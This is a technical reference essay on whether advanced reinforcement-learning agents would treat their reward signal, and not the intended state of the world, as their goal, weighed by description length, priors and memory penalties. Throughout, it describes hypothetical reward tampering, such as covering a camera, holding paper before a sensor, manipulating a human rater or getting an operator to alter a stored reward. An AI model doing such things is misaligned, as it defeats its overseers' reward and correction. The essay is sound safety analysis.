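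A universal prior would often break the tie between mirror-image hypotheses, since an accurate sensor usually takes fewer bits to describe than one that flips its readings. The shower case is less clear. By this reference's own analysis, the robot can keep "reward is a clean house" and add that the sensor fails when wet, or keep the accurate sensor and add that standing in the shower is valuable. Both hypotheses need one exception. If the robot's world model already covers wet electronics, the sensor failure takes almost no extra bits to describe, so the first hypothesis has the advantage. If not, the prior could easily favour the second.

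A better solution is to give the agent evidence about a state that doesn't come from being in that state. The same paper proves that an agent can learn the true rewards if at most q states are corrupt and it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, where a majority vote must be right. Such evidence might come from human behaviour, stories or occasional careful evaluations. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent gets no direct reward signal and has to estimate its reward through experiments, which may themselves reduce that reward.

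### Which designs allow the comparison?

Comparing the description lengths of two reward hypotheses makes sense when the same prior covers both and the difference can affect what the agent does. A reward-modelling agent meets these conditions if its hypothesis language can express both rules. This is the clearest case because both hypotheses can use the same world model.

For AIXI, the comparison is well posed when it is between whole environment programs that make competing predictions of the reward number. Using the payoffs from the earlier toy calculation, this report's own calculation is that covering the camera is the better plan whenever the signal program has a probability above 1/6, which means D is below about 2.3 bits. AIXI could therefore choose to tamper even if the signal program were slightly longer. But the signal hypothesis that sounds shortest, "reward is whatever number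 reaches me", can't be one of the two programs being compared, because it is true by definition in every environment program.

For a value learner, the answer depends on how it handles evidence. Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted agent maximises the reward reading whatever its prior over utility functions, so the lengths of those functions don't affect its incentive to tamper. The restricted agent's incentive does depend on the prior weight of the reward-displaying utility function. If the agent also models corruption, each hypothesis pairs a utility function with an account of how the channel distorts it. A short utility function can then lose to a longer one that needs a simpler account of the channel.

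## Which rule is shorter when the bits are counted?

Which rule is shorter depends on what the agent has to model anyway. If both hypotheses use the same world model, D is the difference in length between their readout rules, and it can be negative, zero or slightly positive. If the signal hypothesis needs a larger world model, D can be positive by thousands of bits. The strong claim requires D to be negative in every case, so it is false, although D is negative in a common kind of case.

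### The argument in five premises

The strong claim has no standard statement, so this version is this reference's own reconstruction:

1. The prior weight of a hypothesis falls as its description gets longer.
2. Both hypotheses use the same world model.
3. Given that world model, the signal hypothesis has a short readout rule.
4. Given that world model, every world-state hypothesis that fits the data has a longer readout rule than the signal hypothesis.
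5. Both hypotheses fit the data equally well.

Premises 2 and 4 together imply that D is negative. Premise 1 gives the hypothesis with the shorter description better prior odds, and premise 5 implies that the data don't change those odds. The argument doesn't strictly need premise 3, because premise 4 already contains the comparison, but the comparison sounds plausible because the signal's rule is short.

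Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often "problematically vague". Here the vague word is "short", which could describe an English phrase, a readout rule or a whole program. Under a universal prior, only the length of the whole program matters. Let M be the length of the world model in the signal hypothesis and R the length of its readout rule, and let M′ and R′ be the same two lengths for the world-state hypothesis. Then, approximately,

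**D = (M − M′) + (R − R′)**

Premise 2 makes the first bracket zero, and premise 4 makes the second one negative.

This formula and the bit counts below are original to this report, and the counts are invented numbers chosen to be easy to add. The abstract of the 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues contains no bit count to compare them with.

### The shortest version predicts nothing

If "the reported number" means the number that reaches the program, then "reward equals the reported number" is a tautology, as it was for AIXI. It takes almost no bits to write, but it doesn't help the agent predict any reward, so its shortness doesn't support premise 3.

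A *two-part code* gives a way to count the bits. To send a record of past rewards to someone who doesn't have it, you first send a hypothesis, then whatever else the recipient needs to reconstruct the record exactly. The total length is the number of bits in both parts.

Suppose the record contains 1,000 rewards of 8 bits each. The tautology takes about 0 bits to state, but knowing that each reward equals itself doesn't help the recipient predict any of them, so you have to send all 1,000 numbers, which takes 8,000 bits. If a 500-bit rule predicts every reward correctly, you only have to send the rule, so the total is 500 bits.

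Counting bits this way is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule. A hypothesis that treats all 256 possible values of each reward as equally likely gives the whole record a probability of 2^(−8,000). The 500-bit rule has a prior weight of 2^(−500) and gives the record a probability of 1, so the odds in favour of the rule are 2^7,500 to 1. The tautology gives the shorter description only for the first 62 rewards, because the 63rd brings its list of numbers to 504 bits.

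None of this favours the world-state hypothesis, because the 500-bit rule in the example could be either a signal hypothesis or a world-state hypothesis, as long as it predicts the rewards. The calculation shows only that the length of the tautology can't be used as the length of the signal hypothesis.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a definition that helps specify a real signal hypothesis. It applies to any feature of the real world that has a value between 0 and 1 at each step. A world model *models* that feature if, whatever actions the agent takes, the model's rewards have the same probabilities as the feature's values. Maximising reward inside such a model is the same as maximising the feature in the real world.

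By this standard, a signal hypothesis is a program whose rewards match the number at some point of the reward channel under every course of action, including those the agent hasn't tried. It has to compute what the number would be if somebody held up a sheet of paper. The tautology can't do that, because it doesn't model the channel or the paper.

### Predicting the signal means predicting the sender

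In the magic-box example, the number in the channel comes from a box that is right by definition. In most real cases a person enters it, so a program that predicts the number has to predict what that person will enter.

In Yudkowsky's strawberry example, the designers want the system to learn about the strawberry on the pedestal. The training labels come from the end of a causal chain in which a second person sees the strawberry, classifies it as a strawberry and presses a button.

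A rule about the button can be very short once a program has computed the press. But to compute the press, the program has to model the second person looking at an object and deciding whether it is a strawberry. Under the signal hypothesis, the world model therefore has to contain some criterion for telling strawberries from scarves, inside its model of that person. The world-state hypothesis needs a criterion too, but as part of the readout rule.

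This is why "whatever she reports" seems so much simpler than "there is a strawberry on the pedestal". The first phrase refers to her judgement without describing it, but a program that makes predictions has to include the description.

That description makes D larger only if the agent doesn't need it for something else. Suppose the criterion takes 60 bits, the rest of the model of the second person and her button takes 200, and a rule that picks out the button takes 20. If the agent could predict all its observations without modelling her, the signal hypothesis adds 280 bits (60 + 200 + 20) to the common world model and the world-state hypothesis adds only the 60-bit criterion, so D is +220. If the agent has to model her anyway, because she also talks to it and moves things around, both hypotheses already include the 260 bits that describe her, her criterion and her button. The signal hypothesis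 then adds 20 bits and the world-state hypothesis adds 60, so D is −40. Only the agent's other observations differ between the two cases.

The people who send the signal are also fallible, which makes them harder to describe. *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong* considers a system that learns what is good from a few examples. The true explanation for those examples is that humans picked them, and humans can be manipulated. They might pick a "marketing example", which is persuasive without being good, or press the button because of a series of flashing lights. A full signal hypothesis has to describe these weaknesses, which a hypothesis about goodness can leave out.

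An agent could shorten the signal hypothesis by leaving out the weaknesses, and the hypothesis would still fit a record in which nobody tried to fool the person. But the agent would then have no reason to expect flashing lights to work, though it might still expect to gain by pressing the button itself. A shorter signal hypothesis therefore tends to predict fewer ways to cheat.

### Does weight fall with length?

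For AIXI, premise 1 is true by design. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* makes the same choice for an agent that a finite computer could run. It models environments as programs in a restricted language. Memory is fixed in advance, every loop has a set number of repetitions, no function can call itself, and programs can draw truly random numbers. Each program q has prior probability 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length.

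The language also has to be *prefix-free*, which means that no complete program is the beginning of another one. Without that condition, the weights could have an infinite sum. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if all of them were programs with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, each length would add 1 to the total.

Designers can also choose a prior that isn't based only on length. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter do this for their sealed-room agent, with almost exactly this question in mind. A human operator sits in the room with the computer and enters a reward. The agent might suppose that its reward is what the operator gives, or what the computer has stored in memory. Both fit the record if nobody has tampered with the memory. The second could lead the agent to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that changes the memory cell.

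(In the terminology used here, both are signal hypotheses, since the operator's entry and the memory cell are two points in the same channel. The operator's entry is closer to the judgement that the designers care about.)

To favour the hypothesis that reward is what the operator enters, the three authors multiply each model's prior weight by β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of working memory the model may use during an episode. An episode ends when the door opens, so a model that keeps the outside world frozen until then needs less memory. If β is ½, a model that needs 100 more memory cells has its weight multiplied by 2^(−100), even if its program is just as short. The agent plans with the single most probable world model instead of averaging over many, so any lead would decide which hypothesis it acts on.

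Premise 5, that both hypotheses fit equally well, is true by stipulation in the magic-box example. It fails if the record contains an error, such as a button press for a scarf. The signal hypothesis then fits better, but that can't explain why someone would expect it to be shorter.

### One world model, two readout rules

Premise 2 is easiest to accept for an agent that knows a lot about its surroundings. Its world model might already include the operators and the keyboard they use to type the reward. One readout rule could then pick out the number they type, and another how satisfied they are.

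*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) contains a proof that shows how few extra bits it can take to turn one hypothesis into another that fits the same data. The proof concerns a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that its leading world models predict. It uses a program μ that describes the true environment and an event E that has never happened. A second program runs μ unchanged but also checks at every step whether E has happened, and once it has, outputs a reward of 0 forever. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so until then the ratio of their weights stays at its starting value, however much data the agent collects.

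Cohen and Hutter use the second program to keep the agent from causing E. As long as that program is among the leading models, the agent's worst-case estimate of its reward for causing E is zero, so it does something else or asks a human mentor to choose. The size of the ratio matters for their guarantee because, with a smaller ratio, the agent has to consider more models to be sure of including that program.

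The proof only requires the ratio to be above zero, but under a universal prior we can estimate it roughly. If describing E and the switch to zero reward takes 30 bits, the second program starts with about a billionth of the weight of μ. The ratio is the same whether μ takes 5,000 bits or 5 billion, since both programs contain μ. The signal and world-state hypotheses can be related in the same way. Both can use the same model of the box, the camera and the light between them, and differ only in the reward they give when something blocks the view.

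A useful inequality follows. With a shared world model, D = R − R′. A readout rule can't have a negative length, so

**−R′ ≤ D ≤ R**

If the signal's rule takes 20 bits, D can't be above +20, however simple the world-state rule is. Premises 2 and 3 alone therefore limit any bias against the signal hypothesis to about a million to 1, and an agent with a long future might well test a hypothesis at those odds. This result is close to the weak claim and doesn't need premise 4. But D can go as low as minus the length of the world-state rule in bits. This asymmetry probably explains most of the strong claim's appeal.

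How often is premise 2 true? Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter say that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists even if it never observed it directly. Their agent sees only text from an operator in a sealed room, but the operator leaves between episodes and comes back changed by what happened outside. An agent whose observations come from people will generally predict those observations better if it models the people and the places they have been.

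They also report some evidence, presented only as a proof of concept, that larger systems take more resources to model. Among agents that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This result is about memory, not description length, but it fits the idea that an agent's world model will leave out the reward channel if the agent can do well without it.

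### Four worked cases

In the first three cases, both hypotheses use a 5,000-bit world model that includes the reward channel, and 20 bits are enough to pick out one quantity in that model. Those 20 bits include the bits needed to find the channel.

| Case | Signal hypothesis | World-state hypothesis | D | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and camera | 5,000 + 20 | 5,000 + 20 | 0 | Even |
| Garden, standard written out | 5,000 + 20 | 5,000 + 60 | −40 | About a trillion to 1 for the signal |
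| Garden, operator's standard reused | 5,000 + 20 | 5,000 + 35 | −15 | About 33,000 to 1 for the signal |
| Chess only | 320 + 5,000 | 320 | about +5,000 | About 2^5,000 to 1 for the world state |

The box and camera example is the one people most often use to introduce the problem. Each readout rule points to one number in the world model, either the number on the box or the number in front of the camera, so D is 0. This refutes the strong claim, which requires D to be below zero for every world-state hypothesis that fits.

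Replacing the magic box with a real data source doesn't necessarily change the result. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen suggests taking economic data from a Bloomberg terminal and sending it to the agent over the internet. If the designers want the published figure to go up, that figure is the world state, and a program can specify it as easily as the number that reaches the agent. If they want people to be better off, the figure is part of the channel, and the world-state rule has to describe how well off people are, which is much harder.

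A gap of zero bits is also a concern, because it gives the two hypotheses even prior odds. In the earlier toy calculation, even odds were enough to make holding up the sheet of paper the better plan.

Suppose a robot looks after a botanical garden. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, mentions this task as one beyond the reinforcement learning of the time. An operator walks round the garden every evening and types in a number for how well it is doing. The robot meets her every day, so it needs a model of her anyway.

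The signal rule points to the number she types and takes 20 bits. The world-state rule has to calculate the right number from the health of the plants, the weeds, the pests and the state of the paths. If that takes 60 bits, D is −40 and the signal hypothesis starts out about a trillion times more likely. For this pair of hypotheses, all five premises hold and the familiar argument gives the right answer.

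Sixty bits is also a very low estimate for such a rule, since it is less than eight characters of text. At 1,000 bits, D would be −980. The argument seems to get stronger as the goal gets more complicated, which would make human values the worst case.

**Reusing the operator's standard.** The robot can predict the number the operator types only if its world model contains her standard for a good garden. If her standard is complicated, that complexity is already in the 5,000 bits. The world-state rule can refer to the standard instead of repeating it, and apply it to the garden as it is rather than as she sees it. Suppose the reference takes 20 bits and changing what the standard applies to takes another 15. The rule is then 35 bits long and D is −15.

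Those 35 bits don't grow with the complexity of her standard. D would be −15 whether the standard took 60 bits or 60,000. So if the agent already models the humans well enough to predict their ratings, "human values are complicated" is a much weaker argument for the signal hypothesis than it appears.

The saving depends on the world model representing her standard as a separate part that a rule can use with a different input. A model could instead predict her typing from the movement of every atom in her body, or from statistical patterns that mix her standard with her eyesight, her mood and the time of day. Extracting the standard from a model like that could take far more than 35 bits, and a rule that extracts the wrong thing may fail as soon as the garden changes. Nobody knows in general how an advanced agent's world model would represent such things, so the saving is possible but not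 guaranteed.

A gap of 15 bits is also easy to overinterpret, because a program's length doesn't divide exactly into a world model and a readout rule. By the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of two things together equals the length for one plus the length for the other given the first, but only up to an error that can grow with the logarithm of the total length. For a total of 5,000 bits, the base-2 logarithm is about 12, and an error of that order would be nearly as large as the gap.

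D can also be positive. Suppose the robot's world model already includes a running measure of how well the garden is doing, because so much of what its camera sees depends on the garden's condition. An efficient code gives short names to quantities that a program uses often. If that measure has a 12-bit name and fits the operator's numbers, D is +8. Premise 4 is then false in the strongest sense, because a world-state rule is shorter than the signal rule.

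For Cohen's chess-only agent, suppose it takes 320 bits to encode the rules of chess and the fact that winning brings reward. The agent observes only chess positions, so the world-state hypothesis needs nothing more. Cohen's version of the signal hypothesis also describes a world with a computer that simulates the games. If that adds 5,000 bits, D is about +5,000.

Instead of a whole planet, the signal hypothesis could add only a memory cell that holds a copy of each result, which might take a few dozen bits. This is a different hypothesis from the world-state one only if something in the program can make the cell differ from the result. Otherwise, the two programs output the same rewards for every possible sequence of moves. By the definition above, the program with the cell then models the wins just as well as it models the cell, and the extra code is unnecessary.

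To be a real alternative, the leaner program has to include some way for the reported reward to differ from what the state of the world implies. For example, one odd sequence of moves might crash the game and leave the cell stuck at 1. If the cell, the sequence and its effect take 60 bits to describe, D is +60 instead of +5,000, which still puts the odds at about a billion billion to 1 against the signal hypothesis. The signal hypothesis therefore doesn't have to include the planet, and the 5,000-bit figure depends on how the hypothesis is written. But D is positive in both versions, because each one contains everything in the world-state program and adds something.

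The result could change if the agent played against people. Human players make characteristic mistakes, and a 320-bit program that contains only the rules of chess predicts them poorly. Over 10,000 games in which the opponent makes 40 moves each, the agent sees 400,000 human moves, which it would not get by playing only against itself. If a model of people saved just 0.05 bits per move, it would save 20,000 bits and be worth including even if it were 5,000 bits long. If that model also covered the computer they were playing on, the 5,000 bits would be in both hypotheses, and D would drop back to the difference between two readout rules.

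Premise 4 explains the differences between the first three cases, and it fails when the world model makes the intended state of affairs as easy to point to as the signal. Premise 2 explains why D jumps to a large positive value in the chess case. When the signal hypothesis requires a world that the agent could otherwise leave out of its model, describing that world will probably add more bits than any saving in the readout rule.

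### Do current agents already model their scorers?

Whether Premise 2 holds for a particular agent is a question of fact. Unlike the chess-only agent, the agents that now write software and carry out research start from language models trained on enormous amounts of text, including descriptions of test scripts, human raters and reinforcement learning. These agents already have the general idea of a scorer, however many bits it takes to represent.

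An agent that knows what scorers are in general still has to work out whether the one that will score its current task is a script or a person, which machine it runs on and what it checks. A coding agent can often find out by reading files. If the text of a scoring script appears among an agent's observations, any program that reproduces those observations has to reproduce the script, whichever hypothesis about reward it contains. The description of the script therefore adds the same length under both hypotheses and cancels out of D.

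An agent that investigates how its scorer works must represent the scorer in some way, but the investigation isn't evidence of how much prior weight the agent gives to the hypothesis that the scorer's output is its reward.

The count is also hard to apply to language models. AIXI receives its reward as an input at every step, so it has a record of numbers to explain. In much of language model training, the reward changes the network's weights but never appears in its input. Cohen makes a related point about ChatGPT in the interview, saying that users couldn't enter rewards on the fly and that the developers supplied them during training. A model trained this way may know a lot about scorers, and may even infer that one is at work, but it has no list of past rewards against which to compare the two hypotheses. Its representation of the scorer lets it express a signal-based goal in fewer bits,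 but whether training favours that goal depends on how training changes the network, which a count of program lengths doesn't include.

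## Does the answer survive a change of programming language or prior?

Most of the gaps in the worked cases are too small to survive a change of programming language. The gap of about 5,000 bits for the chess-only agent would survive many such changes, but a gap of 15 or 40 bits can change sign when somebody adds a single word to the language. A different prior can also reverse the order of the two hypotheses, because some priors penalise running time or memory as well as length.

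### The invariance theorem

Take two *universal* languages, A and B, meaning that each can express every computation. In B, write an interpreter for A, which is a program that reads any program written in A and does what that program would do. Putting the interpreter in front of a description in A turns it into a description in B. If the interpreter is a bits long, then for any hypothesis h:

**length of h in B ≤ length of h in A + a**

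An interpreter of b bits in the other direction gives the same inequality with A and B swapped, so the two lengths of h never differ by more than the larger of a and b. This is the *invariance theorem*. Both a and b depend only on the two languages, not on h.

The theorem limits each length separately. D is a difference between two lengths, and both can move. In the worst case, switching from A to B makes the signal hypothesis a bits longer and the world-state hypothesis b bits shorter, or the reverse with a and b swapped. By this reference's own working:

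**(D in A) − (a + b) ≤ (D in B) ≤ (D in A) + (a + b)**

Suppose each interpreter takes only 100 bits, which is about 12 characters of text. D can then change by up to 200 bits in either direction. A gap of +5,000 keeps its sign, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for gaps of −15, −40 or +60.

### Adding one word

A language need not be exotic to reverse which hypothesis is simpler. In another made-up example, a hospital agent gets its reward through sensor 7, and the designers want the reward to track whether the patient is well. Both hypotheses use the same world model. In an ordinary language, the readout rule "sensor 7" takes 20 bits and "the patient is well" takes 60.

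We can change the language so that every readout rule starts with one extra bit. A 1 stands for a built-in word, and a 0 means that an ordinary rule follows. The built-in word is "sensor 7" in one version of the language and "the patient is well" in another.

| Language | "Sensor 7" | "The patient is well" | D | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 60 | −40 | A trillion to 1 for the signal |
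| "Sensor 7" built in | 1 | 61 | −60 | A billion billion to 1 for the signal |
| "The patient is well" built in | 21 | 1 | +20 | A million to 1 for the world state |

Between the first row and the last, D changes by exactly 60 bits, the most the inequality allows. Translating from the ordinary language takes 1 bit, and translating back takes up to 59.

The earlier refutation of the strong claim also depends on the language. In the box and camera example, D was 0 because pointing to either number took 20 bits. In a language with a built-in word for the camera's reading, D would be negative there too. So the strong claim is true or false only relative to a particular language. The claim that it holds in every universal language is false, since the last row of the table is a counterexample.

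The weak claim also depends on the language. If a language took 300 bits to specify any part of the reward channel and one bit to specify the patient's health, the agent would give the signal hypothesis odds of about 1 in 2^299 and would probably never test it.

### Why more data don't help

People often dismiss the choice of language because the constant is fixed while the data keep growing, so a few hundred bits hardly matter for a long enough record.

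Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains what that defence gets right. For any two fixed languages, the description length per symbol of a growing sequence is the same in both in the long run. But if the languages are chosen after the sequence is fixed, the difference between its two description lengths can be "literally anything".

The signal and world-state hypotheses are each one fixed object, so D matters just as much as the record grows. After a million rewards that both hypotheses predict equally well, the hospital agent's odds between them are still the ones its programming language set at the start.

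A second defence is that agents with different universal priors eventually make the same predictions. Neth objects in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that this convergence is a property of the uncomputable ideal. Any agent that somebody builds will have to use a computable approximation, and different approximations don't always converge. Even full convergence, as in the theorem Hutter reports, would leave open what happens the first time somebody covers the sensor.

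### What a bad language does to AIXI

A bad choice of programming language does limited damage to a pure predictor, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted and can correct its errors. If it uses a universal prior on a deterministic computable sequence, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a multiple of the sequence's description length, so changing the language adds at most a constant to this bound.

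An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs universal priors that make AIXI misbehave. It uses them to show that this limit on what an agent sees removes the protection against a bad choice of prior, and that AIXI can have no general invariance theorem.

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. In their language, every program must begin with m extra bits, which the environment uses to scramble the agent's actions. All 2^m scramblings have the same weight, so the environment receives an effectively random series of actions whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or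 fewer, and the trick stops working if the agent's lifetime gets longer while the language stays the same.

The *dogmatic prior* is more relevant to the reward channel. For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. They assign this environment a weight of ½ and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

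While the agent follows π, the two parts predict the same things, so their relative weight never changes. The agent assigns hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, that is about 99%, so departing from π has an expected value of at most 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI therefore sticks to π as long as it expects π to yield more than 0.01.

As with the sheet of paper in front of the camera, the hypotheses differ only in what they predict for an untried action, and here the prior determines whether the agent ever tries it. With a dogmatic prior built for the policy of tending the garden and never touching the camera, AIXI leaves the camera alone as long as it expects more than ε reward from gardening. With a dogmatic prior built for the policy of covering the camera at once, AIXI does so if it expects more than ε reward from it. Both priors are universal. The claim that AIXI will tamper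 with its reward therefore needs a premise about its language or about how much it has already explored. Ring and Orseau used a premise about exploration.

Leike and Hutter also show that, for a finite lifetime, any policy is the single best one under some universal prior. An established measure of intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. If that prior differs from the agent's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad prior, which stops Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI from taking any action.

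Extra exploration helps with some of this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. But an agent that explores enough to escape a dogmatic prior is also more likely to try changing what the channel reports, for example by holding a sheet of paper in front of its camera.

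### Does simplicity deserve the credit?

Solomonoff's method uses a prior that gives short programs more weight, and it provably learns any computable pattern. Even someone who accepts the points above could take this as a reason to favor short programs, though Sterkenburg doubts that the method works because of simplicity.

His first reason, a mathematical one, is that many other computable random sources can replace the fair coin flips fed to a universal computer and still produce the same family of priors. With those sources, a program's length no longer determines its weight in the usual way, so the link to simplicity depends on how the priors are written down.

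His second reason matters more for D. The method is guaranteed to learn because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight above zero, and the proof makes no use of simplicity. If a hypothesis has weight w, encoding a record of any length with the method's predictions takes at most −log₂ w more bits than encoding it with that hypothesis's predictions.

This reference applies the bound to the hospital agent by swapping the weights of the two hypotheses in the ordinary language, which makes the longer one a trillion times likelier. The prior still gives every hypothesis some weight, and the guarantee for the hypothesis that lost weight gets worse by at most 40 bits in total. As long as the sensor works, the swap doesn't make predictions any worse, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions and have the same combined weight as before. The learning theorems that support Solomonoff's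 method also support the swapped prior, so they give no reason to think that the shorter account of reward is the true one.

The link between simplicity and probability is looser for an agent whose hypotheses are not programs for a universal computer. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) discusses machines that seldom produce some of their simple outputs, and reports a prediction accuracy of only 63% in one such setting. It describes the preference for simpler hypotheses as still valid, but "somewhat weakened". Neural network training may also have a simplicity bias, but Sterkenburg notes that the measure of simplicity used in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) comes from one particular compression algorithm. Program length in a universal language therefore need not describe that bias.

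### Would a natural language settle it?

One could reply that nobody would choose a programming language with a built-in word for sensor 7. If we allow only natural programming languages, perhaps they agree about D.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to define "natural" computers precisely without appealing to taste. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. In his process, a universal computer reads random input until it begins to emulate another computer, which then reads random input in turn, and so on. If the share of time spent on each computer converged, it would measure how natural that computer is, and the choice of starting computer would not matter.

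He proved that no such stable distribution exists on the set of all computers, so the method can't remove the dependence on the machine. In his abstract, he adds that the reason for this failure suggests every other attempt must fail too. That suggestion is best treated as a conjecture, and it is missing from the version of the abstract reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) with the 2010 journal reference. Both versions say that restricting the process to a subclass of computers might remove some of the dependence in some situations. Someone would still have to justify the choice of subclass.

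Sterkenburg also points out that the theory treats all universal machines equally, so an argument for a "most natural" one has to come from outside it. Such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", and the inductive bias is what is in dispute here.

One way to defend a gap of −40 is to find a class of natural programming languages in which the interpreters between any two total less than 40 bits. This seems hopeless, because both interpreters together would have to fit in under five characters of text.

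Comparing the two rules directly is more promising, since the inequality only gives the worst case. A defender could argue that any language without special words for hospitals must build "the patient is well" out of many parts, while a sensor is a single item. I think this argument is persuasive when the world-state rule really does have to list its parts. It is much weaker when the world model already has a short name for the patient's health, as it had for the garden's condition in the case where D was +8. Both rules are then pointers, and the comparison depends on details of naming that no general idea of naturalness settles.

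A *learned* language, which gives short names to whatever the agent mentions often, could make D positive or negative. An efficient code spends about log₂(1/f) bits on a word with frequency f. If an agent learned its vocabulary from human writing, one reference in a thousand might be to somebody's health and one in a million to a sensor of this kind (these frequencies are invented). The name for health would then take about 10 bits and the name for the sensor about 20, so D would be about +10. If the agent instead learned its vocabulary while predicting its own inputs, it would refer to sensor 7 at every step and perhaps seldom to health, and D could easily be negative. To settle the sign, a defender would need to say how the agent learned its language and then look at the vocabulary.

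### One short rule against many longer ones

So far we have used D to compare the shortest signal hypothesis with one world-state hypothesis. But AIXI sums over every program that fits the record, so many long programs can together outweigh a short one. The universal probability that Hutter defines in his guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* is also a sum over every such program.

Suppose the hospital agent's record fits 32 different world-state rules. In one, reward follows the patient's temperature; in another, her ability to walk unaided; in a third, whether a good doctor would send her home. Each takes 25 bits, and they have always agreed so far. The signal rule takes 20 bits. Their weights, apart from the shared world model, are:

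**32 × 2⁻²⁵ = 2⁵ × 2⁻²⁵ = 2⁻²⁰**

The 32 world-state rules together have exactly the same prior weight as the signal rule, so the agent starts with even odds between signal and world state. But D is −5 for every pair, so the strong claim still holds in this example. The strong claim could therefore be true without AIXI favouring the signal.

Adding up weights like this makes sense only when the rules make the same prediction. All 32 rules predict that blocking the sensor brings no benefit, so the agent can add their weights together when deciding whether to block it. The rules may differ on which treatment to give, in which case the agent has to weigh each one separately.

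The signal hypothesis is also a class of rules. In the magic-box example, reward could follow the number in front of the camera, the number on the wire or the number in a memory cell. If each of these rules takes 20 bits, their combined prior weight is 3 × 2⁻²⁰, equal to that of 96 world-state rules of 25 bits each.

Tampering near the start of the channel should work under more of these three rules than tampering near the end. A sheet of paper changes the number at all three points, so all three rules predict that it will work. Overwriting the memory cell changes only the last number, so the camera and wire rules predict no gain. If only the three signal rules and 32 world-state rules survive, the agent gives the sheet of paper a 75% chance of working and the memory edit a 25% chance.

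A complicated goal probably has more near-variants than a sensor does. If the number of variants that fit the data doubles with each extra bit of length, the variants at each length add as much total weight as those one bit shorter. But many variants are available to both classes. "Until next Thursday" can be added to a rule about a patient or a rule about a wire, so it multiplies both classes by about the same factor. Which class is larger therefore depends only on how many basic rules each contains, and nobody seems to have counted those for a realistic agent.

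### Penalising running time

Length isn't the only cost a prior can take into account. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior* in 2002, and Filan, Leike and Hutter studied priors of this kind in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). In a simple version, a program of n bits that runs for t steps has the weight

**2⁻ⁿ / t**

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. If the signal program takes Tₛ steps to reproduce the record and the world-state program takes T_w, this reference's working gives

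**D with the time penalty = D + log₂(Tₛ / T_w)**

The penalty is mild because it grows with the logarithm of the running time. In the garden example with D = −40, the signal program would have to run about a trillion times slower than the world-state program to lose its advantage. When both programs run the same world model, their running times will be close, since nearly all the steps go into simulating the garden and the operator. If a world-state rule checks every plant and adds 10% to the running time, its penalty rises by only 0.14 bits.

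The effect can be larger when the programs don't share a world model. A program that predicts the operator's ratings by simulating her brain might take a billion times as many steps as one that applies a formula to the plants, and the penalty would then be about 30 bits. This penalty counts against the signal hypothesis if only that hypothesis needs the simulation, but against the world-state hypothesis if the signal can be predicted with a quick statistical shortcut and the true state of the garden can't. A speed prior can therefore favour either hypothesis, depending on which takes fewer steps to compute.

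### Penalising memory

The prior that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter gave their sealed-room agent penalises memory instead.

Each world model in the construction is a Turing machine with two phases. During an episode, the machine outputs observations and rewards, and can use only a work tape of ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can't output anything, but it has an unlimited tape on which it can update its simulation of the outside world without counting toward the ℓ-cell limit.

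The first version of the paper specified only that a model's weight is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the complete formula:

**weight ∝ 1 / (S² · N_S) × β^(ℓ + log₂ S)**

S is the number of the machine's internal states, and N_S is the number of machines with S states. The first factor divides a share of 1/S² equally among those machines. Since there are far more large machines than small ones, each large machine gets much less. This is the familiar preference for short descriptions. The second factor is the memory penalty. Doubling the number of states counts as one more memory cell, because it lets the machine remember one more bit.

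In bits, each extra cell costs log₂(1/β). Suppose the hypothesis that reward is what the computer has stored is 40 bits shorter than the hypothesis that reward is what the operator enters, but needs 100 more cells to follow what might happen to the computer after the operator leaves. With β = ½, the penalty is 100 bits, and a 40-bit lead becomes a 60-bit deficit. Any β below about 0.76 reverses the order. (The lengths are invented.)

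The guarantee rests on the Space Requirements Assumption, the earlier assumption about memory and the outside world. This assumption applies to sufficiently accurate world models that aren't *benign*. A model is benign if its reward doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused.

The proof then takes three steps. First, a small enough β makes it very likely that the agent's leading model eventually uses no more memory than the true one. Second, the leading model becomes as accurate as the assumption requires. Third, an accurate model that isn't benign would need more memory than the true one, which the first step makes very unlikely. So as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1.

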